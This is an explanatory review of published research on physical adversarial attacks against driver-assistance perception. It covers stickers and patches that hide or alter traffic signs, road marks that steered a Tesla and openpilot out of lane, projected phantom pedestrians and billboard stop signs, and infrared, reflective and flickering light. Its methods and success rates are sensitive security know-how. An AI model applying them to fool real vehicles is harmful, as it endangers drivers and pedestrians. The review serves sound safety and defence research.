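The cars were 2023 and 2024 models, which the researchers borrowed or rented. The paper lists five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but one is a decoy to help keep the tested cars anonymous. Of the four tested cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both. These five functions, three attacks and two surrogates gave 30 combinations. The researchers ran each combination three times, on the roof of an empty car park, at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons.

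The researchers judged each run by the car's display. An attack failed if the display showed the right sign when a driver would need it. A stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it, but these cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, because the limit doesn't apply before then.

Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, the only one that could read both stop signs and speed limit signs. No attack hid a speed limit sign from that car. One success came from Eykholt's attack and the other from Zhao's, and each worked with only one of the two surrogates. The 2022 attack fooled none of the four cars.

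The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. The gap is partly because the older rates are generally shares of video frames in which a detector went wrong, while the new one is the share of whole drives past a sign in which the attack worked. Eykholt's attack had transferred in only 18.9% of frames in the original outdoor test, but one version of it hid the stop sign from the vulnerable car every time.

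Wang and colleagues could only guess why a commercial product would be weaker than a research model. They suggest that the maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that a long development cycle may have kept newer network designs out of the car.

### What the cars remember

To find out why so many attacks had failed, the researchers tested whether the cars kept a sign in memory after it was hidden. They parked a car, showed it an ordinary roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds. Their displays showed a speed limit as they passed the spot, and the car that could also read stop signs displayed the stop sign until it had passed.

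One second of clear view was enough for the car to store the sign in memory. A hiding attack that fails for one second during the approach can therefore fail altogether on a car that stores signs this way.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The only car that any attack fooled had a memory, while the fourth car, which read only stop signs, retained nothing in any run, and all six attacks on it failed too. The scoring may partly explain these failures, since an attack counted as a failure if the stop sign appeared on the display at any point before the car passed it. The fourth car's detector may also have resisted the attacks. Wang and colleagues say only that memory may be "one major factor".

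### Measuring a whole drive

Wang and colleagues introduced two measures of attack success that apply to a whole drive, using the example of an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate over the video frames is 50%. But on a car that remembers the signs it has detected, a hiding attack with this pattern always fails and an appearing attack always succeeds.

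Let $d$ be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the minimum time the car needs to see a sign to memorise it. The car covers $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ segments, each of which gives the car one chance to memorise the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, the probability that it does is the product of its success rates in the individual segments.

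Experimenters rarely measure success in exactly those segments. They usually divide the approach into $n$ equal stretches, of five metres for example, and report a success rate for each. A stretch contains $m/n$ memory segments, so its rate enters the product that many times. With $h_i$ as the hiding rate in stretch $i$, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole drive is

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

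An appearing attack succeeds unless it fails in every segment. With $a_i$ as the appearing rate in stretch $i$, the researchers calculate the chance of failing throughout and subtract it from one:

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

With five memory segments and a 50% success rate in each, SysHA is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and SysAA is about 97%. Five segments is realistic if a sign stays in view for five seconds and the car needs one second to memorise it. When the success rates per segment are equal, an appearing attack always does at least as well as a hiding attack, because it needs to succeed in only one segment, while a hiding attack must succeed in all of them.

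Wang and colleagues then filmed the three hiding attacks outdoors and calculated both kinds of rate. They averaged the whole-drive rates over three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph, and over memory times from 0.05 seconds to one second. The white-box columns below cover the detector each attack targets, and the transfer columns give averages for six other research detectors.

| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, whole drive | Transfer, frames | Transfer, whole drive |
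|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Wei Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The success rate of Eykholt's attack drops from 56.8% to 6.6% because the attack is weak close to the sign. It hid the sign in almost every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Zhao's attack worked in more than half the frames at every distance and still had a whole-drive success rate of 45.1%. So memory does not rule out hiding attacks, but they need to keep working until the car reaches the sign.

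The formula lowers the average transfer rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% found on the cars. This supports the idea that memory explains a good part of the gap, but the exact figures are uncertain because they depend heavily on $t$, and the tests on cars showed only that one second is enough. With the measured rates for Eykholt's white-box attack and a speed of 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if a car needs a full second and about 2% if it needs half a second.

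The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same alteration in the same light is likely to have similar effects from one second to the next. If so, the formula underestimates hiding attacks and overestimates appearing attacks. The results on the cars were all-or-nothing, which would be unexpected if the outcomes within each drive were independent.

SysHA also doesn't measure when the car detects the sign. If a stop sign appears on the display five metres before the line, the attack counts as a failure, although a car at 30 mph could no longer stop in time. Eykholt's attack would often cause such late detections. A late detection makes little difference to a driver who is watching the road, but a car that relied on its camera to brake for stop signs could run past the line. A measure for driverless vehicles would have to count late detections as successful attacks.

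The formulas can change which attack looks more effective. Zhao and colleagues published both a hiding and an appearing attack, and in white-box tests the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames. Over a whole drive, however, the appearing attack has the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the rates are 64.2% and 12.4%. Refining an appearing attack adds little to its whole-drive success rate. One refinement raised the share of frames in which the attack succeeded by 22 percentage points, but the whole-drive rate was already 98.2% without it.

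### How far the results reach

With only three runs per combination, the test could have missed a few moderately reliable attacks, though not many. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs, and one that works 58% of the time, as McAfee's alteration did, has about a 7% chance. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would have changed completely. Earlier tests of such attacks on commercial cars had tried each one only once.

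The low speed probably helped the cars resist the attacks. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph, so the slower car gets far more chances to memorise the sign. Suppose that the car needs one second to memorise it and that an attack succeeds in 90% of the segments. Under SysHA, the attack then has a 9% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 68% chance at 30 mph. The researchers drove at 5 mph because that was the car park's speed limit. Some of the 28 combinations that failed there might have worked on an ordinary road.

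All the tests also took place in strong afternoon sun, so they did not cover rain, dusk or night. The temporary signs on the roof were not on any map, so the cars had to rely on their cameras. That made the tests a better measure of the cameras alone, but on a public road a car with map data might have had a second source for the speed limit.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five listed brands, including the decoy brand, although the researchers tested only one model from each of the other four. A maker may use different cameras and software in different models, as Tesla has done over the years.

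The researchers informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to reveal which result belonged to which model. This protects the companies and may deter imitators, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the maker of the vulnerable car has fixed the problem.

The 28 failures also don't cast doubt on the earlier demonstrations by McAfee and by Morgulis and colleagues. Those mostly changed the number that a car read, while Wang and colleagues tried to hide the sign. How memory affects a misread number depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the driver sees the last reading before the car passes the sign, and otherwise the first. Wang and colleagues left that question to future work.

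### False signs on two more cars

They had not tried appearing attacks on their four cars either, although their formulas predict that such attacks should work well. Ma and colleagues tried them in 2025, and their generated images fooled production cars from two brands in 97% of runs. They placed the images either straight ahead or off to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. One target was a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and on one of the cars they also tried a warning sign for children crossing. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays. After each run the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not affect the next run.

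The 97%, compared with 6.67% for hiding attacks, fits the prediction, but memory may not be the reason, because the images had also worked well against research detectors without such memory. Both groups kept their cars anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the two samples of cars overlap. Isolating the effect of memory would require testing hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength on the same car.

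Ma and colleagues checked the cars' displays but not their speed or braking, so they did not establish whether cruise control would have acted on the false 5 km/h limit, as the 2016 Tesla's cruise control did on a false 85 mph limit.

Some tests with real vehicles don't use the vehicle's own software. *AdROD* (2026), a paper about a detector designed to resist attacks, reports outdoor trials with an altered stop sign and results from a third-party vehicle security challenge. In both, a separate camera supplied the images to research software, so the results are for that software, not the sign reader of any car on sale.

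## Can markings on the road steer a car out of its lane?

Yes, although researchers have published few tests on real cars. In the clearest case, a few small marks at an intersection led a Tesla Model S with 2018 software into the oncoming lane. Most of the other evidence comes from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and much of it is from simulation. All the systems tested are level 2.

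### From painted lines to steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides automated lane centering into three steps. First, a neural network finds points on the lane lines in the camera image, and the software fits a curve through the points on each line. Second, a controller plots a path midway between the two curves and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Third, the car turns the wheel towards that angle, a little at a time.

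If $l(d)$ and $r(d)$ are the sideways positions of the left and right lines at a distance $d$ ahead, the planned path is

$$p(d) = \frac{l(d) + r(d)}{2}.$$

A one-metre error in one line therefore moves the path by half a metre, while equal errors in opposite directions cancel out.

An error in one camera frame has almost no effect, because the car limits how fast the wheel can turn. In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the limit was 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if the error made the controller command a 90° turn, the wheel would move only 1.25° before the next frame arrived. At 45 mph, that would shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

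A small steering error can take a car out of its lane if it persists. A car in the middle of a 3.6-metre American highway lane has about 0.735 metres to spare on each side. Under a steady sideways acceleration $a$, it moves $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ in $t$ seconds, so it reaches the line in 2.5 seconds if $a$ is about 0.24 m/s². That is roughly a fortieth of the acceleration due to gravity, and about what passengers feel in a gentle bend.

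Lane centering also tends to correct itself. When the car drifts, the middle of the lane moves the other way in the camera image, and the controller steers back. If the network misplaces the whole lane by a constant amount, the car settles that far off centre. To take the car out of its lane, the error has to keep pulling the path sideways as the car moves, even though each movement changes the camera image.

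### A Tesla that was too good at finding lanes

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Model S running Autopilot version 2018.6.1. A single large neural network handled many of the car's vision tasks, including lane detection. Other software filtered the network's output, built a live map of the surroundings and passed the result to the steering controller.

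The researchers first tried to make the lane detector miss a real lane line. Heavy changes to the camera image worked, but fainter ones left the detected line almost intact. On a real road, they removed the left line from the car's display, but only with alterations so conspicuous that they expected any driver to notice. They concluded that the lane detector was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

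They then tested whether a system so good at recognising poor lines would also mistake other marks for lines. With Autosteer on, the car took a few inconspicuous marks at an intersection for a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The researchers thought the car should have ignored any lane that led there, but it steered only by the lanes its cameras had detected.

The weakness may be a side effect of tolerating worn paint, but the link to Tesla's training data is only the researchers' guess. It could be tested by training the same network with and without images of damaged lines and comparing how readily each version accepts stray marks. The controller also contributed to the failure, since it could have rejected the false lane if it had checked which side of the road the car was on.

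The same report describes a software intrusion that let the researchers steer the car with a gamepad. Tesla said it had already fixed the main vulnerability with security updates in 2017 and 2018. The intrusion is a separate problem from the road markings, which required no access to the car.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also published a reply from Tesla, which called the marks "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla praised the effort and skill involved but said the report did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty programme. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the work highlighted safety concerns but fell outside the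 accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) gave a fuller account in *Too Good to Be Safe*. Several of them worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same car model and software version, so their results are not independent confirmation. They treated the lane detector as a black box, feeding it altered images and recording which lanes it detected. In all five scenes they tested, including an underground garage and a dirty corner, they found faint marks that produced a false lane.

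Jing and colleagues then put marks on a real road. At a crossroads, the car, steering itself at an average of more than 40 km/h, swerved 5.1 metres to the side and continued in the oncoming lane. They describe one such drive and give no success rate. Tesla confirmed to them that the marks could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but did not mention plans for a fix.

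### Dirty patches on marked roads

The Tesla followed false lanes where there were no real lines, but lane centering is mainly meant for roads with lines. Sato and colleagues therefore tested whether an attack could work on marked roads. They targeted openpilot, a comma.ai system that owners can add to an ordinary car. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* that openpilot supports more than 300 vehicle models and has over 10,000 users.

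Sato and colleagues used openpilot's published code to design patches that looked like dirty road repairs and left the real lane lines visible. They ran four kinds of test and counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time.

| Test | What the researchers simulated or injected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | The patch and the car's movement | Success in 97.5% to 100%, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
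| Miniature road with a printed patch | The scale of the road; the camera stood still | openpilot asked for 24.5° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | The whole scene and the car | A collision in every run, from 18 starting positions on each of two roads |
| Toyota Camry on a quiet road | The perception errors | The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the errors |

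Separate tests showed that a printed patch on a miniature road can fool the real camera and lane model, and that a real car, a Camry, will follow the resulting errors. The researchers never drove a full-size car over a full-size patch, because they had no private test track and openpilot would not engage below 28 mph on the Camry. The ten collisions show what happens after perception has failed, so they don't measure how often a patch on the road would succeed.

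The tests also show that the Tesla result does not extend easily to marked roads. When Sato and colleagues drew false lane lines beside the real ones, the attack worked in 2.5% to 53.75% of scenarios, depending on how much of the road they altered. Their crafted patches succeeded at least 46 percentage points more often under the same conditions. Real lane lines therefore offer some protection against crude marks, but little against a pattern designed for the particular network.

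The patches also transferred between three versions of openpilot's lane model, with an average success rate of 63%. The versions differed considerably in design, which suggests that they shared a weakness. However, one developer made all three, and Sato and colleagues could not test whether the patches would work on Tesla's or General Motors' software.

### Why a better score can mean worse driving

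Developers usually compare lane detectors by how closely the detected lines match lines people marked on test images. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) tested whether those scores predict where a car goes. They compared four research models that detect lanes differently. SCNN classifies every pixel, UltraFast picks one position per row of the image for each line, PolyLaneNet fits curves, and LaneATT adjusts a set of straight candidate lines.

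The standard accuracy score checks each line at a set of heights $H$ in the image:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \text{tp}_i,$$

where $\text{tp}_i$ is 1 if the detected point is within 20 pixels of the true one and 0 otherwise. Sato and Chen calculated this score for 60 attack scenarios, using only the two lines of the car's own lane. They then connected each model to openpilot's steering software and simulated 40 attack scenarios on recorded highway drives. The driving columns give the share of scenarios in which the car moved at least 0.735 metres to either side within 2.5 seconds.

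| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, crafted patch | Accuracy, drawn line | Driving, crafted patch | Driving, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 78% | 98% | 95% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 72% | 98% | 70% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 58% | 90% | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 68% | 78% | 48% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy both without an attack and with a line drawn on the road, but the line still moved the car out of position in 95% of the driving scenarios with LaneATT. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack but was the hardest to steer off course.

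The accuracy score can be a poor guide to steering because it counts misplaced points regardless of how they affect the car's path. If a model places both lane lines 25 pixels too far out, its accuracy is zero, but the car still drives straight because the midpoint hasn't moved. Shifting both lines 15 pixels to the left moves the path, yet accuracy is 100%. The score also gives distant points the same weight as near ones, although near ones matter more for control. In some of Sato and Chen's images, SCNN scored better than PolyLaneNet even though SCNN's lines curved sharply away from the real lane and PolyLaneNet's stayed roughly parallel to it.

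This doesn't make PolyLaneNet a safe choice. The models had learned from brighter, clearer images than those in the driving test, and LaneATT may have fitted them too closely. Even without an attack, the simulated car strayed at least 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in 5% of drives with PolyLaneNet and 20% to 30% with the other three models. PolyLaneNet also has a known bias towards straight lines, because most lines in its training data were straight. That bias helps on a highway, but it could itself be a learned shortcut, and it might make the model fail on a winding road.

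### Newer systems and natural marks

Recent research still relies on openpilot and simulation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers marks that nobody placed on purpose, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. The researchers built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator and tested lane detectors on 14 kinds of disturbance. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average, and by 7.20% for shadows, the most disruptive kind.

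Sato and Chen's results show that small drops in accuracy like these don't reliably predict where the car will go. Zhang and colleagues also had openpilot drive in the simulator, where some of the disturbances led to wrong decisions and crashes.

The most realistic recent test used light and shadow on the road. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), researchers installed a device running openpilot 0.9.5 in a 2022 Honda Civic and drove it along a mock lane in a controlled area. The system mistook bright strips within a shadow for lane lines, and the car left the lane and hit cardboard barriers. Unlike the earlier openpilot study, this test combined a real trigger, a real camera and a moving car. But the mock lane was only 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of a highway lane and narrower than the Civic, so the test is weak evidence of how far the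 car would stray on a normal road.

In simulation, the same attack caused violations in up to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. A detected false line did not always move the car, because openpilot could still use the kerb or the real markings. The researchers added a tracker that checked lines for consistency over time, and it rejected 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes. Tracking can therefore help lane detectors, as it does sign detectors, but a tracker has difficulty rejecting a false line that stays in the same place from frame to frame.

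Some newer driving systems replace the lane detector with a network that draws a live map of lines, road edges and crossings from several cameras. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that no one had studied physical attacks on such systems before. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), researchers marked a closed private road by hand, filmed it and ran the footage through MapTR, a mapping network. Digital versions of the marks had removed every road element from the map or filled it with false boundaries. The real marks had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers analysed the footage afterwards, so the test did not show how a car would have driven with the altered map.

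End-to-end planners may fail in yet another way. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded driving data to test patches designed for physical use. In one recorded drive, the patches raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, but no planner left the road or drove the wrong way.

Published road-marking tests are lacking for recent production cars running the manufacturer's own lane-centering software. The Tesla results come from a 2018 software version, and the Camry and Civic were running openpilot. Researchers have also misled a Tesla with lane lines projected at night, but that work is from 2020. Published evidence doesn't show whether current cars would follow the marks that fooled the Tesla running 2018 software, or how a robotaxi with a detailed map would respond.

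### Would the driver correct the car?

Tesla's reply reasonably describes how level 2 systems are meant to work. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel may feel it turn before understanding why. But drivers are an adequate safeguard only if they spot the trigger beforehand or react in time once the car starts to leave its lane.

Most people don't seem to spot the triggers. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people with driving experience a series of driver's-seat images and asked at each whether they would take over from the automated steering. With the most visible patch, fewer than 20% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, and fewer than 25% one second before, just as the patch was about to take effect. With the two subtler patches, fewer than 15% would have taken over at 2.5 seconds, about as many as for a plain road repair. In the shadow study, 83.6% of participants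 did not notice the false lines in videos of simulated driving. But neither study tested people in a moving car, so they don't show how drivers would respond to an unexpected pull on the wheel.

The harder problem for drivers is reacting in time. In the openpilot scenarios, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds, well under the 2.5-second reaction time that Sato and colleagues took from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. That figure is for braking in ordinary driving. A driver already holding the wheel may be quicker, but drivers who rely on automation may be much slower. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

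Jing and colleagues make a similar argument, but their numbers are weaker. They calculate that the Tesla took 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react to an unexpected event. A car driving straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to do that, more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 m/s², which is still a sharp swerve, the same movement takes about 1.8 seconds. A driver might have had time to begin correcting, though part of the car would already have been in the wrong lane.

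Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a highway simulator and injected steering errors similar to those a road patch might cause. Without any intervention, every run ended with the car out of its lane or in a collision. A simulated driver who took 1 second to react prevented 78% of these accidents, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds.

These results look better for the driver than the 0.9-second figure suggests, probably because the injected errors were milder and the car drifted more slowly. How much a driver can do depends on how fast the error builds up. The simulated driver also always responded to a lane departure warning or to a car that came too close to the line, while a real driver may be looking elsewhere. However, Chen and colleagues counted any departure from the lane as an accident, and on an empty road a driver could often steer back without harm.

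The car's other safety features may not prevent a crash. In the Camry tests, the lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detection that had gone wrong. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attribute this to Toyota's cautious settings, which reduce false alarms, though the cardboard boxes may also have been poor stand-ins for a car.

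Emergency braking can even hinder a driver who is trying to avoid an accident. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, when errors affected both the steering and the distance to the car in front, a driver acting alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and a check on unsafe commands reduced that to 50–52%, mainly because the brakes had priority over the driver's steering.

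## Can projected images and light create or hide things?

Projected images have made a Tesla brake for a nonexistent pedestrian and steer into the oncoming lane. Light has also made perception software miss or misread real signs and vehicles, but mostly in tests on research models, and the researchers did not measure how these errors would affect a production car's driving.

When someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, the camera records the scene accurately, but the network mistakes the flat picture for a person. Light can also interfere with the camera, so that the image is already wrong when it reaches the network. An accurate image still contains evidence that the pedestrian is a projection, such as its surroundings and the way the light falls, and a network can learn to use that evidence. Training cannot restore parts of an image that glare has wiped out.

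### Phantom pedestrians, signs and lanes

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested flat images, which they called phantoms, on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They used a Tesla Model X, with two successive versions of the Autopilot hardware, and a Mobileye 630, a camera unit that alerted the driver in these tests.

The team began with a projector, at night, when projections are visible. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected on the road. In some press accounts it stopped, but the researchers' own description, which Paganini (2020) reprinted, mentions only the slowdown. The Tesla also detected a projected car as a real one. When the researchers projected lane lines that veered to the other side of the road, Autopilot followed them across the yellow line. The Mobileye unit read a projected road sign as real and gave the driver the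 wrong speed limit.

After their work with projectors, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues turned to advertising screens. *Demo* (2021) describes adding a stop sign to a video advertisement for a fraction of a second, so that people would hardly notice it. A Tesla on Autopilot drove along a closed campus road towards a television playing the advertisement, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye unit also gave false alerts in response to altered video. The team used a television because they did not want to hack a real roadside billboard. They predict that the method would also work on highway billboards.

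A briefly projected image can be enough to make a car brake, because its software must react quickly to real signs and people and can't wait long for confirmation. The image may be gone before the driver looks for the cause, and unlike a sticker, it leaves nothing on the road for an investigator to find.

### A flaw of design

Nassi and colleagues say that phantoms are "definitely not bugs". A classic software exploit relies on a programming error, which the maker can often fix with a few lines of code. With phantoms, the code works as written, and the flaw, in the researchers' view, is that nobody trained the detectors to tell real objects from fake ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which covers projected lane lines on a test track, similarly describes phantoms as exploiting what a model is meant to do. The term "learned shortcut" therefore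 fits them poorly. Nassi and colleagues did show that a model can learn to make the distinction, by training a separate detector to pick out phantoms from camera images.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance. A projected pedestrian has no depth for them to measure, but the car still acted on the camera's detection. Nassi and colleagues could not inspect Tesla's software, but they suspect it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy.

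Such a policy can be reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that the pedestrian is real, $C_m$ the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b$, or

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}.$$

If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ that a person is there exceeds about 1%. When the camera clearly detects a person and the other sensors don't, $p$ falls below that threshold only if the other sensors are very reliable. The threshold is higher on a fast road with traffic close behind, because needless braking is more dangerous there.

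Nassi made the same point in a Wired article, republished on Ben-Gurion University's site as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. He said a system that ignored everything its other sensors could not confirm would probably have some accidents. Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, disagreed. He said robotaxis with lidar had solved the problem, because lidar measures distance and does not respond to a changed picture.

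Miller's argument is strong for a projected pedestrian but weaker for a sign on a billboard, because real signs are also flat and a car normally needs its camera to read them. The Ben-Gurion team did not test a car with lidar. Lidar can also register phantoms. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a self-driving test vehicle stop for an obstacle that did not exist.

### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

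The researchers kept both companies informed from May to October 2019. According to the researchers in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because its unit had seen an image of a street sign and was right to accept it. This fairly describes what a sign reader does. The consequences are limited when the unit only alerts a driver, but the same argument would be a poor defence of a car that brakes by itself.

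Tesla declined to comment on a car whose internal configuration someone had changed. The researchers had used an experimental stop-sign function in one early demonstration, which they left out of that version of the paper. They responded that the function had nothing to do with the car braking for the pedestrian or swerving into the oncoming lane.

After the billboard tests, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot needs a fully attentive driver, much as it had said about the road markings. Its reply didn't dispute what the car did. Mirsky answered that people don't use Autopilot that way.

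### Light that changes the camera's image

Studies of light that disturbs the camera have mostly stopped short of the car's behaviour.

| Source of light | What the researchers tested | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared laser on a sign | Research models, with images from four cameras | The models' output |
| Reflective patches lit by headlights | Research models, then a Toyota and a Nissan | The models' output, then the dashboard display |
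| Invisible flicker on a sign | A research classifier, with a vehicle camera on a moving car | The classifier's output |
| Emergency vehicle lights | Open-source detectors, with footage from seven driver-assistance cameras | The detectors' output |
| Light pulses aimed at a camera | Seven separate cameras, then openpilot in a parked car | The image, and the path shown on openpilot's screen |

Disturbing the camera and deceiving the network can overlap. In the laser and flicker studies, the researchers also tailored the light to mislead a particular network, which isn't necessary with emergency lights.

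### Infrared light and reflective patches

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some vehicle cameras lack one to improve night vision. These cameras show infrared light as a false colour, such as purple or magenta.

*Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that shines an infrared laser onto part of a traffic sign. A driver would see an ordinary sign, but the camera records a coloured mark that works much like a sticker. The success rate reached 100% indoors, with nothing moving, and was at least 80.5% outdoors, with the camera in a car travelling at up to 13 km/h.

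The attack works only on cameras without the filter, and car makers rarely disclose whether their cameras have one. As far as the researchers know, the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack it, but the team did not test whether the laser would fool a Tesla.

Later attacks do not need a laser. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) could choose which wrong sign the network would output, and their attack succeeded more often than earlier infrared attacks across a range of distances and angles and in bright light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) extends the idea to an infrared display, also to attack sign classifiers.

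Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, which is why road signs shine in headlights. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) put patches of this material on signs. The patches are hard to notice by day, but they change how a sign looks to a car's camera when the car's headlights are on. In their preliminary study, *WIP*, the patches fooled a detector up to 100% of the time in simulation and up to 90% in physical tests.

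In *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025), the same group then tested the patches on two production cars, driving a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note past a 30 km/h sign 20 times each. Without the patches, the Toyota recognised the sign in 19 runs and the Nissan in 18. With them, the figures fell to eight and five. In the published examples, the Toyota kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, and the Nissan displayed 60.

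These results are striking for a hiding attack because none of the attacks Wang and colleagues tried in 2024 hid a speed limit sign from a production car. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that their patches did better because headlights keep them lit throughout the approach, so a car that stores the signs it detects has fewer chances to store the right one. They drove at only 5 km/h, and, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the slow approach may have helped the cars resist the attack.

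Against the research models, however, the patches worked less well close to a stop sign. They hid or changed the sign in most frames when the car was far away, but in 28% to 78% of frames in the last stretch, depending on the model and speed. A car that stores the signs it detects could well register the stop sign there, though perhaps late. The patches on a 65 mph sign worked in at least 96% of frames at every distance.

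The group argues that a misread sign immediately affects how a car controls its speed. This happened with McAfee's Tesla, but the tests on the Toyota and the Nissan covered only the display.

### Flicker too fast to see

Most vehicle cameras scan an image row by row, so a light that flickers quickly can brighten some rows and leave others dark. The camera records coloured stripes where people see steady light.

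Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit a stop sign this way and drove towards it at about 10 km/h. They used a camera model from the reference hardware for Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The detector still found the sign, but the classifier often misidentified it.

Random stripes had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone did not cause the errors. Stripes designed for the classifier caused more errors, but they drifted across the sign as the car moved. The classifier misread 54.5% of frames, and its most common wrong answer accounted for only 22.4%. Software that checks for consistency could reject such unstable readings.

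The team therefore made the light adapt to the car's movement. In the best run, which the abstract reports, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 94% of frames, but the average was only about 50%. A version that let the attacker choose the wrong answer averaged about 83%, but it needed a device attached to the target car. Guo and colleagues did not test the effect on driving, because they knew of no public driving software that acted on signs read from the camera.

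### Emergency lights

Ordinary emergency lights can also disrupt detection. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, filmed a parked car with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and ran the video through open-source detectors. With its emergency lights off, the detectors identified the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights flashing, their confidence fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. A detector that discards results below a set confidence threshold would repeatedly lose and regain the car.

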